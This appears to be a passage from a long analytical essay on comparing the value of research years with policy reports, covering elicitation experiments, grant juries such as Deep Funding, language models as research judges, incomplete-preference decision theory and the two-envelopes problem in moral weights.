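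Sempere had expected the exercise to produce a usable unit, but he became more sceptical that either the individual or the combined answers were good guesses. Part of the problem was that some participants didn't know whether "value" meant a document's total value, its counterfactual value or its Shapley value, which is a way of dividing credit among everyone who contributed. He also pointed out that participants had spent little time on the task and might have done better with more.

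In September 2022 he asked the same people two forms of question. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* describes how six participants, four of them from the March exercise, judged nine grants. The grants included $100,000 for the organisation AI Impacts and $1,145,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. Sempere asked participants to estimate, in hindsight, each grant's counterfactual value, which could be small even if the project itself was valuable.

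The participants first used the app, which now accepted ranges such as "1 to 10". They then built a tree of estimates, comparing each grant with a reference grant in its category and the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Five of them used both methods, so there were 45 cases where the same person gave two 90% intervals for the same grant. The two intervals did not overlap in 19 of those cases. One participant's intervals did not overlap for six of the nine grants, and another's for one.

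Some of this was overconfidence. Many of the intervals spanned only one order of magnitude, which Sempere thought too narrow, though some participants may have been estimating expected values instead of what actually happened. The form of the question probably also mattered. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, write that one of the more disturbing findings in the social sciences is that different tasks lead people to express different preferences. A funder who asks for *r* in only one way won't discover whether the answers depend on how the question is asked.

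Each participant then saw both of their own estimates and settled on a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants. The new estimates mostly agreed. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the politics of AI, all six final intervals contained 50. The narrowest ran from 48 to 90, but the widest ran from 0.1 to 1,000, so it would have overlapped with almost any other estimate.

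The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, which Sempere estimated as 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. He guessed that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate all the grants that effective altruists make in a year. He recommended the method for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For more important decisions, he preferred to model how a grant has its effect, as he did when he roughly estimated how much a governance centre reduces existential risk.

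### Policy priced in researchers

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* covers a larger group, made up of a blogger's readers with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking. The blogger received 61 responses and kept 50 after removing those that failed a comprehension check or had other problems. Respondents valued various goods relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. These goods included $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that one such researcher was worth $125,000, though individual answers varied widely.

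The ratios that readers worked out from the medians give these approximate values.

| Good | Value in extra technical researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| Improving big companies' safety orientation by 5 percentage points | 20 |
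| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 |

One reader found the last row "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". The United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion budget, yet the respondents were indifferent between improving its AI policy by 5 points and giving a grantmaker $8.1 million more. The reader admitted to being biased but thought the respondents overrated the alignment community relative to the government.

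The blogger mostly agreed but countered that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so perhaps a grantmaker with $8 million could improve policy by 5 points. If so, the money is worth at least as much as the improvement, because it could buy that improvement. Someone could therefore accept the $8.1 million figure and still think that policy matters enormously, as long as they also thought it was cheap to influence. The reader's objection is to the combination of those two beliefs.

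The dispute was also about what "5 percentage points" meant. The survey defined it as a shift in the centre of the possible US policies from the 50th percentile of goodness to the 55th, by the respondent's own standards. Another reader took it to mean a 5% gain in the government's competence, which they thought was close to zero, so they concluded that 32 video makers could easily achieve more. After seeing the definition, they still leaned towards the video makers, because they saw little difference between policies at those two percentiles.

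Similar doubts affect the reference item. The blogger had rounded the median to $100,000, and one commenter said that adding a person to a MATS cohort costs only a quarter or a fifth of that. Another replied that the last person admitted is worse than the typical graduate, and that others have usually paid for hundreds of hours of preparation. The survey asked about the typical graduate, so the median doesn't show whether MATS should expand.

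Medians can also give misleading exchange rates. Suppose three respondents value a journalist at 2, 10 and 1 researchers, and a lobbyist at 1, 8 and 9. The medians are 2 and 8, so a lobbyist seems to be worth four journalists, even though two of the three respondents value a journalist more. Geometric means are less prone to this problem because the ratio of two geometric means always equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios.

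### Why people agree

Participants in the grants exercise began by disagreeing with each other, and even their own individual answers were inconsistent, but they ended in agreement. They may have learnt from each other. If one person knew that a fellowship's graduates had left the field, for example, the others would be right to adjust their estimates when they heard this. Leech had suggested after the March exercise that large disagreements usually come down to a crucial fact that some people haven't thought of, since hardly anyone can think of all the relevant facts alone.

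They may also have deferred to whoever seemed most confident. If five people independently misjudge a grant's value by a factor of about 10, their geometric mean will typically be wrong by a factor of less than 3. If four of them copy the fifth, the mean will be wrong by a factor of about 10, even though all five answers agree. Sempere noted that deference could still help if the group correctly identified who knew most about each grant.

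Anchoring could have the same effect without any discussion. Sempere had given everyone a briefing on the grants, and some participants complained that it contained his own opinions, though others found them useful. He wasn't very worried, because an accurate anchor does little harm, but said he would keep to facts if he ran the exercise again. In the AI grantmaking survey, the answers barely changed when the blogger separated people with policy experience from those with technical experience. This might mean the answers were robust, or that readers of the same blog had picked up the same views.

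Sempere treated convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and proposed checking it against a separate group that had not heard the discussion. Keeping the estimates from before the discussion also helps. Leech suggested judging how fragile those estimates were by how much they changed.

### Rare successes

Zhang, who took part in the March exercise, objected that he had very little intuition about the counterfactual impact of a piece of research unless he had thought hard about it. He thinks the impact of research is heavy-tailed, meaning a few works account for most of it, and that it depends on whether very specific chains of events occur. For example, a report might matter because one funder read it and made a different decision. He added that this might just be an excuse for his poor rankings.

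A simple example shows why intuition struggles here. Suppose each policy report has a 1% chance of changing a law, a change worth 1,000 research years, and is otherwise worthless. The expected value of a report is then 10 research years, so *r* = 10 and programme B wins. But there is an 89% chance that none of B's twelve reports changes a law. Someone who followed a hundred such reports would have a 37% chance of seeing none succeed. If the true probability were 0.1%, *r* would be 1 and A would win, but following a hundred reports would not reliably show which probability was right.

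Descriptions of people cover just as much variation. One reader of the grantmaking survey thought that the impact of researchers who fit its description of an exceptional technical researcher might vary by a factor of more than 10,000.

Policy reports are a proxy, and people judge proxies badly even in simpler cases. In an experiment on pollution, Fischer and colleagues tested Keeney and Raiffa's conjecture that valuing a proxy requires more complicated inferences than people can make consistently. In the model that fitted best, people rely on how important each objective seems in general. Fischer and colleagues also tested a "best guess" model and a "worst case" model.

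The models imply opposite errors in valuing reports. A judge who pictures a report's most likely effect will usually picture nothing happening and undervalue the report, while one who starts from the general importance of policy will probably overvalue it, as Fischer's subjects overvalued emissions. Pairwise elicitation also requires judges to give a rate of substitution. Fischer's subjects did not seem to have worked one out, so a precise answer may not reflect any prior belief.

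### Jurors who divide money

Deep Funding, a scheme to pay for open-source software that the Ethereum blockchain relies on, has tested pairwise comparison with real money. Its organisers ask for proposals, often from people who build AI models, on how to divide a sum among many projects. Human jurors compare pairs of projects, and the organisers use the jurors' answers to judge the proposals.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) covers 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. Jurors chose the more valuable project in each pair and said how many times as valuable it was. Two jurors who saw the same pair chose the same project 63% of the time for Ethereum's main components and 89% of the time for the smaller pieces of software beneath them. The analysis attributes the higher agreement to the greater variety among the smaller pieces, which ranged from critical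 libraries to minor utilities. These pieces differed more in importance than in kind, so the 89% doesn't show that people find it easy to compare a report with a research year.

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If each juror independently picks the better project with probability *p*, two jurors agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 63% corresponds to each juror picking correctly about 76% of the time, and agreement of 89% corresponds to about 94%. But the 63% comes from only 60 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 51% and 74%. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer and that jurors don't tend to make the same mistakes.

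Jurors who thought for longer did not give noticeably different answers, and the analysis suggests encouraging more and faster decisions. That suggestion seems premature because the thinking times were only the gaps between votes, and nobody had an independent measure of which answers were correct.

Allan Niemerg, who later took over collecting jury data, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed about which of two projects should rank higher 40% of the time. The median multiplier they gave was 5, but the values that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. He concluded that jurors had exaggerated differences by a factor of about three.

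Some of that gap may be noise. Suppose one juror says that X is worth 5 times Y and another says that Y is worth 5 times X. The median multiplier is 5, but the best-fitting ratio is 1, even if neither juror tends to exaggerate. Jurors who disagree about the order 40% of the time will produce many such pairs.

A single extreme answer can also move a lot of money. One juror valued Solidity, a programming language, at 999 times Remix, a tool for writing programs. After the organisers combined this with the other answers, Solidity received roughly 25% of the funding. The juror had no way to see this effect in the app.

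How much such an extreme answer counts depends on the formula used to combine the answers. Suppose three jurors compare two projects and answer 2, 2 and 999. The geometric mean is 16 and the median is 2. Deep Funding's trial used Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. If the boundary between small and large errors is one unit of natural logarithm, the combined answer is 3.3. In *Deep Funding*, David Gasquez, who took part in the modelling competition, complains that the choice of formula strongly affects who gets paid and that nobody has a clear process for making it. He also objects that there is no test of whether the final weights are any good.

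Gasquez suggests asking only which project is better, not by how much. People can probably answer this more reliably, but their answers don't measure value on their own. The usual model for such answers, Bradley–Terry, takes the probability that *i* beats *j* to be *i*'s strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If 60% of jurors prefer one project, it is 1.5 times as strong. If jurors compared programme A with a version that has 31 research years instead of 30, they would all prefer the second version. The model would then make it infinitely stronger, although it is worth at most about 3% more. This is because the model measures how consistently jurors prefer one item to another, and they can be very consistent about a tiny difference.

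In the next round, which had $350,000 to allocate, Niemerg's new interface gave jurors AI-written summaries of the projects, which they liked more than any other feature. But only about 20 jurors completed the full process in three months. He now recommends that a project receive money only if someone associated with it has served as a juror. This would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also be judging their competitors.

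### Language models as judges

Language models can supply comparisons much more cheaply. One competitor in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* used nine models to make 612 comparisons among 45 projects, about as many as all the jurors in the trial had made. The results predicted the jurors' comparisons well.

Niemerg had less success when he asked a model to imitate particular jurors. The model tended to choose whichever project came first and to give round multipliers such as 5. He therefore gave it a comparison calculated from existing weights and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. The interface showed jurors the resulting suggestion as a point of reference. If jurors now agree more with each other or with the model, the shared suggestion may be the reason.

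Several studies compare models with people as judges of research. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts and a set of models score 50 research proposals. *Style over Substance* (2026) compared models with human reviewers on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. For *LigBench* (2026), PhD-level AI researchers chose the better of two ideas in 100 pairs, and a model made the same choices.

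| Study | Measure | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IdeaScientist* | Correlation of scores | 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.59 (best three) |
| *Style over Substance* | 1 minus the gap between scores | 0.835 | 0.791 to 0.882 |
| *LigBench* | Same choice, overall rating | | 71% |
| *LigBench* | Same choice, contribution | | 79% |
| *LigBench* | Same choice, soundness | | 73% |

The models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the comparisons slightly favor the models. In *IdeaScientist*, the 0.56 is the correlation between two experts, while the models' figures are correlations with the average of both, which is less noisy than either expert's scores. A third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the first two would correlate with their average at about 0.63, a little above the best model.

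The measure in *Style over Substance* also rewards caution. A reviewer who gave every paper a typical score would never be far from the other reviewers, but their scores would be useless for choosing between papers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than that and would score an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time. The study still warns that agreement doesn't rule out systematic bias from a paper's language.

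Low agreement between people also makes the models hard to test. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality* (2026) argues that disagreement among reviewers limits how far any outside system can agree with them. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared proposals written by a model with proposals derived from published papers. They could choose either or call it a tie, and all three gave the same answer 5% to 12% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if each had picked one of the three answers at random.

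Comparing papers with each other may not be better than scoring them one at a time. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that direct scores ordered papers about as well as rankings built from comparisons. The direct scores put nearly every paper above the threshold for acceptance. But after the researchers adjusted the scores to accept the right proportion of papers, they agreed better with human reviewers than rankings from Elo, a chess rating system, did. Direct scoring also needed only 24% as many calls to the model as Elo.

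Huang and Zhou also checked the scores against later citations. Human scores correlated with citations more strongly than the models' scores did. However, when the model rated papers in groups, its scores still correlated somewhat with citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores. This is a better test than agreement alone, though citations are only a proxy.

A correct ranking is also not enough when programmes differ in cost, because it doesn't show how much more valuable one is than another. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) measures accuracy only by rank correlation, because funders rank applications and can rescale a model's scores to match the human ones. Rescaling preserves the order but can turn a score twice as high as another into one only 10% higher.

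These studies compare papers with papers and proposals with proposals, so they don't directly test whether a model could estimate *r*. A model that imitates a group of evaluators will also reproduce their definition of value. The Unjournal (2026), which commissions public evaluations of research, has a prototype that uses AI to score papers, calibrated on 353 decisions by its own team. The scores estimate how useful it would be to evaluate a paper, so a prominent but flawed paper can score above a rigorous but obscure one. The prototype's instructions also exclude conceptual, non-quantitative AI governance papers. A funder who used the scores to compare research with policy reports would be applying priorities designed for another purpose.

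One way to test accuracy is to ask about future events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which language models and 346 people judged 870 pairs of new ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would do. The Federation of American Scientists has published a similar proposal for science funding, in which reviewers forecast the probability and value of a project's possible outcomes and the funder can later score the forecasts. For example, a reviewer could forecast whether a government will adopt a report's recommendation within two years, and the funder could check. Someone would still have to judge how many research years the adoption was worth.

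## Ranking when the exchange rate is uncertain

A funder who asks people or models for *r* will usually get a range rather than a single number. Suppose a committee agrees only that a policy report is worth between half a research year and eight research years. B's lead over A, in research years, is

(10 + 12*r*) − (30 + 2*r*) = 10*r* − 20,

which could be anything from −15 to 60, so the committee can't rank the two programmes. If it then learns enough about what reports bring about to raise the lower bound to 3, the lead is at least 10. B wins, although the committee still doesn't know *r* to within a factor of two.

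The lead changes in a straight line as *r* rises, so the committee only has to check the two ends of the range. Further work would settle the ranking of A and B if it raised the lower bound past 2, but not if it only lowered the upper bound from 8 to 5. Both A and B beat C whenever *r* is above 1.27, so a committee with a range of 1.5 to 8 and enough money for two programmes could fund A and B without ranking them.

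With more than two kinds of output, the committee needs a set of acceptable weights. Suppose B also trained 24 more fellows than A. The committee thinks a fellow is worth between 0.5 and 1 research years, and a report is worth at least two fellows and at most eight research years. On a graph, these limits enclose a four-sided area. B leads by 2, 24, 72 and 84 research years at the corners, so it ranks ahead of A for all the weights inside the area.

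### Unanimity over a set of values

In these examples, one programme ranks above another only if it does so at every acceptable exchange rate. Decision theorists have long studied such preferences. Standard expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning a person can compare any two options. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory without that assumption. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), Aumann found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

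A central result comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They considered someone choosing between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Dubra and colleagues showed that if the person's preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, and the outcomes form a compact metric space (a finite list is one example), there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

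*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) for every *u* in 𝒰.

For the committee, 𝒰 contains the function *R* + *rP* for every *r* from 0.5 to 8. When two functions in the set rank two options differently, the person "reserves a judgment" (*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, 2026).

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such a preference as the unanimous view of a family of complete preferences, and notes that the decision-maker may be several people. This describes a committee whose members each have a definite *r*. It also explains the small-improvement argument. A committee with a range of 0.5 to 8 can consistently hold that an option with 31 research years and 2 reports is better than A but not better than B, without ranking A against B.

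The unanimity rule has an odd consequence when chance is involved. With *r* between 0.5 and 8, the committee can't rank programme E (18 research years and 6 reports) against either A or B. But an even mix of A and B beats E at every *r*, as in the discussion of data envelopment analysis, and a coin toss between A and B has the same expected value as that mix. The committee should therefore prefer the coin toss to E, even though it knows the toss will give it a programme it doesn't consider better than E.

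*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses a larger set that avoids this result, containing every utility function that never falls when either quantity rises. One of these functions gives 1 to any programme with at least as much of both outputs as E, and 0 to everything else. A and B both get 0, so the coin toss does too, and the larger set doesn't rank it above E. But this set ranks individual programmes only by dominance, so the committee would have to discard everything it had learnt about *r*.

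### How often each programme wins

Unanimity gives an unlikely exchange rate the same veto as a likely one. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) uses a probability distribution over the weights instead. The analyst draws a set of weights at random, ranks the programmes with it, and repeats this many times. In the version that *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model and the scale construction problem* (2013) describes, one first finds *W*ᵢˢ, the set of weights that put programme *i* in place *s*. If *f* is the probability density of the weights, the "rank acceptability index" is

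*b*ᵢˢ = ∫ *f*(*w*) d*w*, taken over *W*ᵢˢ.

This is the probability that programme *i* comes in place *s*. If every *r* between 0.5 and 8 is equally likely, the indices are as follows.

| Programme | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 90% |

SMAA can also show what someone would have to believe to choose each programme. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies the method to rankings of countries, recommends it partly because decision-makers can learn which weights put an option first without fixing the weights beforehand. Here, *r* averages 1.25 in the draws that A wins and 5 in the draws that B wins.

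These frequencies don't reflect the size of each win. If *r* had a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 20, A would have a 90% chance of winning by 10 research years and B a 10% chance of winning by 180. If policy reports occasionally have enormous effects, the programme that usually wins may well be the wrong choice.

The frequencies also depend on a distribution that someone has to supply. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats the distribution as part of the information about preferences. Without such information, analysts can draw the weights from a uniform distribution, but the result then depends on how the exchange rate is expressed. The committee could have stated its range the other way round, with a research year worth between 0.125 and 2 reports. A wins 80% of the time if every value in that range is equally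 likely, whereas A and B each win half the time if the logarithm of *r* is uniform.

*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) points out that rank acceptability indices generally don't give a complete ranking, and describes using a value function near the centre of the acceptable set instead. This has the same problem, because the centre depends on how the committee expresses its range. If the range is in research years per report, its centre is 4.25, which favours B, but if it is in reports per research year, the centre is 1.0625, which favours A.

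### Relative value functions

A funder who works out each programme's value separately can draw the wrong conclusion even from a well-chosen distribution for *r*. Suppose the committee's range for *r* is 2.5 to 8. A is then worth between 35 and 46 research years, and B between 40 and 106. B leads by at least 5 research years at every *r* in the committee's range, because an *r* low enough to bring B down to 40 also brings A down to 35. A funder who looked only at the two programmes' ranges of value could miss this, because they overlap, and think A had a chance of being better.

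Some preferences do work by comparing ranges. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, study when intervals of utility, instead of single numbers, can represent preferences. Under the usual rule, one option beats another only if its whole interval is higher. A committee that followed this rule would fail to rank A and B, although it had enough information to do so.

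QURI proposed relative value functions partly to avoid losing such information. A relative value function is code that takes two items and returns a probability distribution over the ratio of their values. QURI's main example is the value of an extra dollar to an average person. This is very uncertain, so someone might estimate it at 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and the value of $5 at 0.005 to 500 minutes. A reader who treated these estimates as independent would think there was about a one-in-three chance that $1 was worth more than $5. The ratio of the value of $5 to that of $1 is obviously about 5, but the reader would put it anywhere between 0.0015 and 17,000.

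The independent calculation allows the $5 to go to someone rich while the $1 goes to someone poor. QURI's code prevents this by storing the random draws. A second example adds a 0.001% and a 0.005% chance of death to the items. The cost of the smaller risk might be anywhere from $10 to $10,000, and the larger risk is 4.7 to 5 times as bad. The code draws a cost for the smaller risk and reuses that draw for the larger one, so their shared uncertainty cancels in the ratio. Four lines defining the items, plus some supporting code, are enough to fill in all sixteen cells of a table of ratios.

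A function for A and B would similarly draw *r* once and use it for both. With *r* between 2.5 and 8, its estimates of B's value would range from 1.14 to 2.30 times A's. With separate draws, they could range from 0.87 to 3.03 times A's.

One reader illustrated the practical appeal of comparing outputs directly with two conferences and two forum posts. People can compare the two conferences fairly precisely, and the two posts as well, but they are much less sure how many posts a conference is worth. Three comparisons, only one of them hard, are enough to work out how all six pairs compare. The uncertainty in the hard comparison doesn't affect the easy ones, but it would if people first converted everything into a unit such as "speed-up years".

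QURI claims several other advantages. An evaluator can start comparing projects before anyone has agreed on a unit, and can add a unit later as another item on the list. Different groups can work on separate lists and combine them approximately if the lists overlap. Two people who disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war may still agree on how climate projects compare with each other, so they can share most of their estimates.

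QURI describes a list of values in a single unit as one row of the full table, with the other rows as additional information. A reader objected that one row is enough to generate the rest, since the ratio of *i* to *j* is the ratio of *i* to the unit divided by the ratio of *j* to the unit. QURI replied that this works only if the correlations are kept, and that they almost never are in single-unit lists. The benefit therefore seems to come from storing the correlations, not from doing without a unit. QURI's own code begins by setting the value of $1 to 1.

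Writing the functions takes programming skill, and QURI expects large ones to become very complicated. It hopes that AI-generated code will make them easier to write. Estimators and users would need training and new software to store and display the results. Forecasters could predict the ratios, but a panel would probably have to make subjective judgements to score their forecasts. Ratios between single items also don't show what happens when projects overlap. If two projects are perfect substitutes, funding both is worth no more than funding one. QURI suggests that later functions could accept lists of projects.

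Zero and negative values cause a different problem. If a report might be worth nothing, the ratio of a research year's value to the report's might be infinite, which makes the average ratio useless. If both values are negative, the ratio is positive and looks the same as a ratio of two positive values. QURI imagines two modellers who agree that one meat-substitute project has twice the effect of another, but the second modeller thinks both projects do harm because of their effects on insects. The modellers give the same ratio, although the second would fund neither project.

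QURI's remedy is to return a pair of values, or a longer list, drawn jointly. A ratio of 2 could then appear as 2:1 or −2:−1. QURI describes these pairs as "scale-invariant", meaning that 5:8 is the same as 50:80. Rescaling every draw by the same factor is harmless, but if each draw can be rescaled by a different factor, the pairs don't determine which item has the higher expected value.

### Which value stays fixed

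Suppose the committee thinks *r* is either 0.5 or 8, with equal probability. If it fixes the value of a research year at 1, a report is worth 4.25 research years on average, and B wins by 61 to 38.5. If it instead fixes the value of a report at 1, a research year is worth either 2 reports or 0.125 reports, which averages 1.0625, and A wins by 33.9 to 22.6.

| | A, in research years | B, in research years | A, in reports | B, in reports |
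|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 31 | 16 | 62 | 32 |
| *r* = 8 | 46 | 106 | 5.75 | 13.25 |
| Average | 38.5 | 61 | 33.9 | 22.6 |

Both calculations use the same counts and the same distribution of *r*. Within each row, the same programme is better, and by the same ratio, in either unit. The choice of unit changes how much is at stake in one row compared with the other. Choosing the worse programme loses more research years if *r* is 8, but more reports if *r* is 0.5.

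Counting pages instead of reports didn't change the ranking earlier, because a report had 50 pages whatever it was worth. Here, converting from research years to reports doubles every value if *r* is 0.5 and divides it by 8 if *r* is 8, so the change of unit multiplies the influence of the *r* = 0.5 row relative to the *r* = 8 row by 16.

The two-envelopes puzzle involves a similar reversal. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You choose one and call the amount in it *x*. The other envelope holds 2*x* or *x*/2 with equal probability, which averages 1.25*x*, so it seems you should switch. But by the same argument, someone holding the other envelope should switch to yours.

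*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) analyses several versions of this argument. If *A* and *B* are the amounts in the two envelopes, the average of *B*/*A* is 1.25, but that is not a reason to choose *B*. The choice should depend on the ratio of the averages, E[*B*]/E[*A*], which is 1 here if the averages are finite. The unit *x* tends to be larger when you hold the fuller envelope, so the loss of half of *x* is as large, on average, as the gain of a whole *x*.

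Ackermans also gives a condition under which a variable unit is safe. The possibilities must divide into cases such that each option is worth a constant number of units within each case, and the unit has the same expected value in every case. The total amount in both envelopes meets this condition. Your envelope holds a third or two thirds of the total, and the total has the same expected value either way, so each envelope's expected value is half that of the total. For the committee, a research year is a safe unit if its expected value is the same whether *r* is 0.5 or 8.

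In general, write *a* for the value of a research year and *b* for the value of a report, on some scale that means the same thing in every scenario. B has the higher expected value when 10E[*a*] + 12E[*b*] is greater than 30E[*a*] + 2E[*b*], which simplifies to

E[*b*]/E[*a*] > 2.

Since *b* = *ra*, the left-hand side equals E[*ar*]/E[*a*]. This is an average of *r* that weights each scenario by the value of a research year in that scenario. A distribution of *r* doesn't include those values, so the committee needs the joint distribution of *a* and *b*. Each choice of what to hold fixed is a different assumption about that joint distribution.

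| What the committee holds fixed | Resulting *r* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A research year | 4.25 | B |
| The geometric mean of a research year's value and a report's | 2 | Tie |
| The sum of a research year's value and a report's | 1.57 | A |
| A report | 0.94 | A |

The geometric mean treats both outputs alike, but that symmetry isn't evidence of what a research year is worth. The tie it gives here depends on the assumption that a research year is worth four times as much if *r* is 0.5 as if *r* is 8. The sum was a safe unit for the envelopes but isn't here, because its expected value may differ between the two scenarios.

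The more uncertain *r* is, the more the choice of unit matters. Suppose a funder's best guess for *r* is 2, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 40 and a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). With a research year as the unit, *r* averages about 10.5. With a report as the unit, 1/*r* averages about 2.6, which implies an *r* of about 0.38. The researchers in Sempere's exercises gave values that covered a far wider range than this.

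Bounds on *r* avoid this problem. If *r* is certainly between 3 and 8, B has the higher expected value whichever unit the committee uses, because a weighted average of *r* can't fall outside the range of *r*. The choice of unit also doesn't affect the probability that B is better, once the committee has settled on a distribution for *r*.

### Two elephants and a human

People who compare the welfare of different species have repeatedly run into this problem. In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik imagines that one can spare either two elephants or one human from the same temporary pain, and that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. If all animals count equally, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human. If they count in proportion to their neurons, it is half as good. With equal credence in both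 views, helping the elephants is worth on average 1.25 times as much as helping the human, but helping the human is also worth on average 1.25 times as much as helping the elephants.

Tomasik thinks the solution depends on whether the uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose one cares only about the activity of certain neurons, and has measured it in humans but not in elephants. A human then has a known value of 1, two elephants have a value of 0.5 or 2, and helping the elephants is better in expectation. If the uncertainty is instead between two moral views, he thinks neither choice is really better in expectation. Each view has its own utility function, and multiplying that function by any positive number doesn't change how it ranks the choices. Multiplying the values of the neuron-counting view by 1,000 gives the human an average value of 500.5 and the elephants 251, which reverses the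 ranking.

Research funders can face either situation. If a funder only wants to reduce existential risk but is unsure how much reports and research years reduce it, the uncertainty is about a fact, and existential risk is a common scale for every scenario. If *r* is uncertain because the funder can't decide how much a more informed public debate matters compared with scientific knowledge, Tomasik's pessimism applies.

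He considers a proposal to rescale each view so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, which makes the elephants and the human exactly equal. He doesn't endorse it in general, partly because it would probably favour selfishness for anyone who gives some credence to egoism, since it is easier to improve one's own life by a given fraction than to improve the lives of all animals by the same fraction. Like other methods that equalise ranges, it can also change how two options compare when a third is added. Applied to A and B at *r* = 0.5 and *r* = 8, it gives a tie. If C is also available, A wins by 0.59 to 0.5, although C is worse than A at every *r*.

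Tomasik prefers a "moral parliament", in which factions representing the different views bargain with one another, and each directs some of the resources to its own projects. This avoids a common scale, but again results in splitting the budget.

### Fixing the human

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has estimated how the capacity for welfare of several farmed species compares with that of humans. It gives humans a value of 1 under every theory it considers and averages the other animals' values across those theories. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* defends this choice. Its main argument is that people know from experience how bad their own pain is, whichever theory of brain size is right. Someone with a migraine doesn't feel better or worse on learning how much chickens suffer. So if evidence changes the ratio between humans and chickens, the estimate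 for chickens should be the one to change.

The defence also relies on the project's assumption that pleasure and pain are all that matter. If so, brain size and behaviour are only evidence of how much an animal feels, and the uncertainty is factual.

Readers objected that an alien could make the same argument. Suppose a human and an alien meet in space, and each can help save either a human or an alien who is drifting away. The human knows nothing about alien brains and guesses a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many, and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. If value is proportional to neurons, an alien is worth about three humans on average. The alien reasons the same way and concludes that a human is worth about three aliens. So the human tries to save the drifting alien, and the alien tries to save the drifting human,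 although their situations are identical.

The reply was that the human and the alien may reasonably disagree, because each has evidence the other lacks, namely their own experience. Another point in reply was that the probabilities in such examples are hard to sustain. If human and alien experience can each be worth only *N* or *N*/2, and one is worth twice the other, then someone who discovers that human experience is worth *N* also knows that alien experience is worth *N*/2, so the odds of alien experience being worth twice as much or half as much are no longer even.

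Another reader accepted this reasoning but said it requires a prior, an estimate made in advance of how good or bad conscious experience could be. People would then have to ask whether their own experience was stronger than expected. The reader had never seen anyone try this and doubted that it made sense.

The defence is harder to apply to research. A funder has no direct experience of what a research year is worth, and the doubts about *r* may well be doubts about research years. It is reasonable to hold the value of a research year fixed if the doubt is whether officials read policy reports, and B then ranks higher. If the doubt is whether a research programme's basic approach works, it makes more sense to hold the value of a report fixed, which puts A first.

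*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* illustrates this with a tuberculosis charity and a lead poisoning charity. An infallible oracle says that the ratio of the tuberculosis charity's value per dollar to the lead charity's is either 10:1 or 1:2, with equal probability. If one would respond to either ratio by revising only one's opinion of the lead charity, then the lead charity is worth either 0.1 or 2 times as much as the tuberculosis charity. The average is 1.05, so the lead charity comes out slightly ahead, even though the oracle's ratios seem to favour the tuberculosis charity.

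When both values are uncertain, one option from the same defence is to look for something that the competing views value equally and for the same reasons. In its example, two theories agree completely about pleasure and pain, but only the second values autonomy. One can use pleasure and pain as the common unit and work out the value of autonomy from the trade-offs that the second theory allows.

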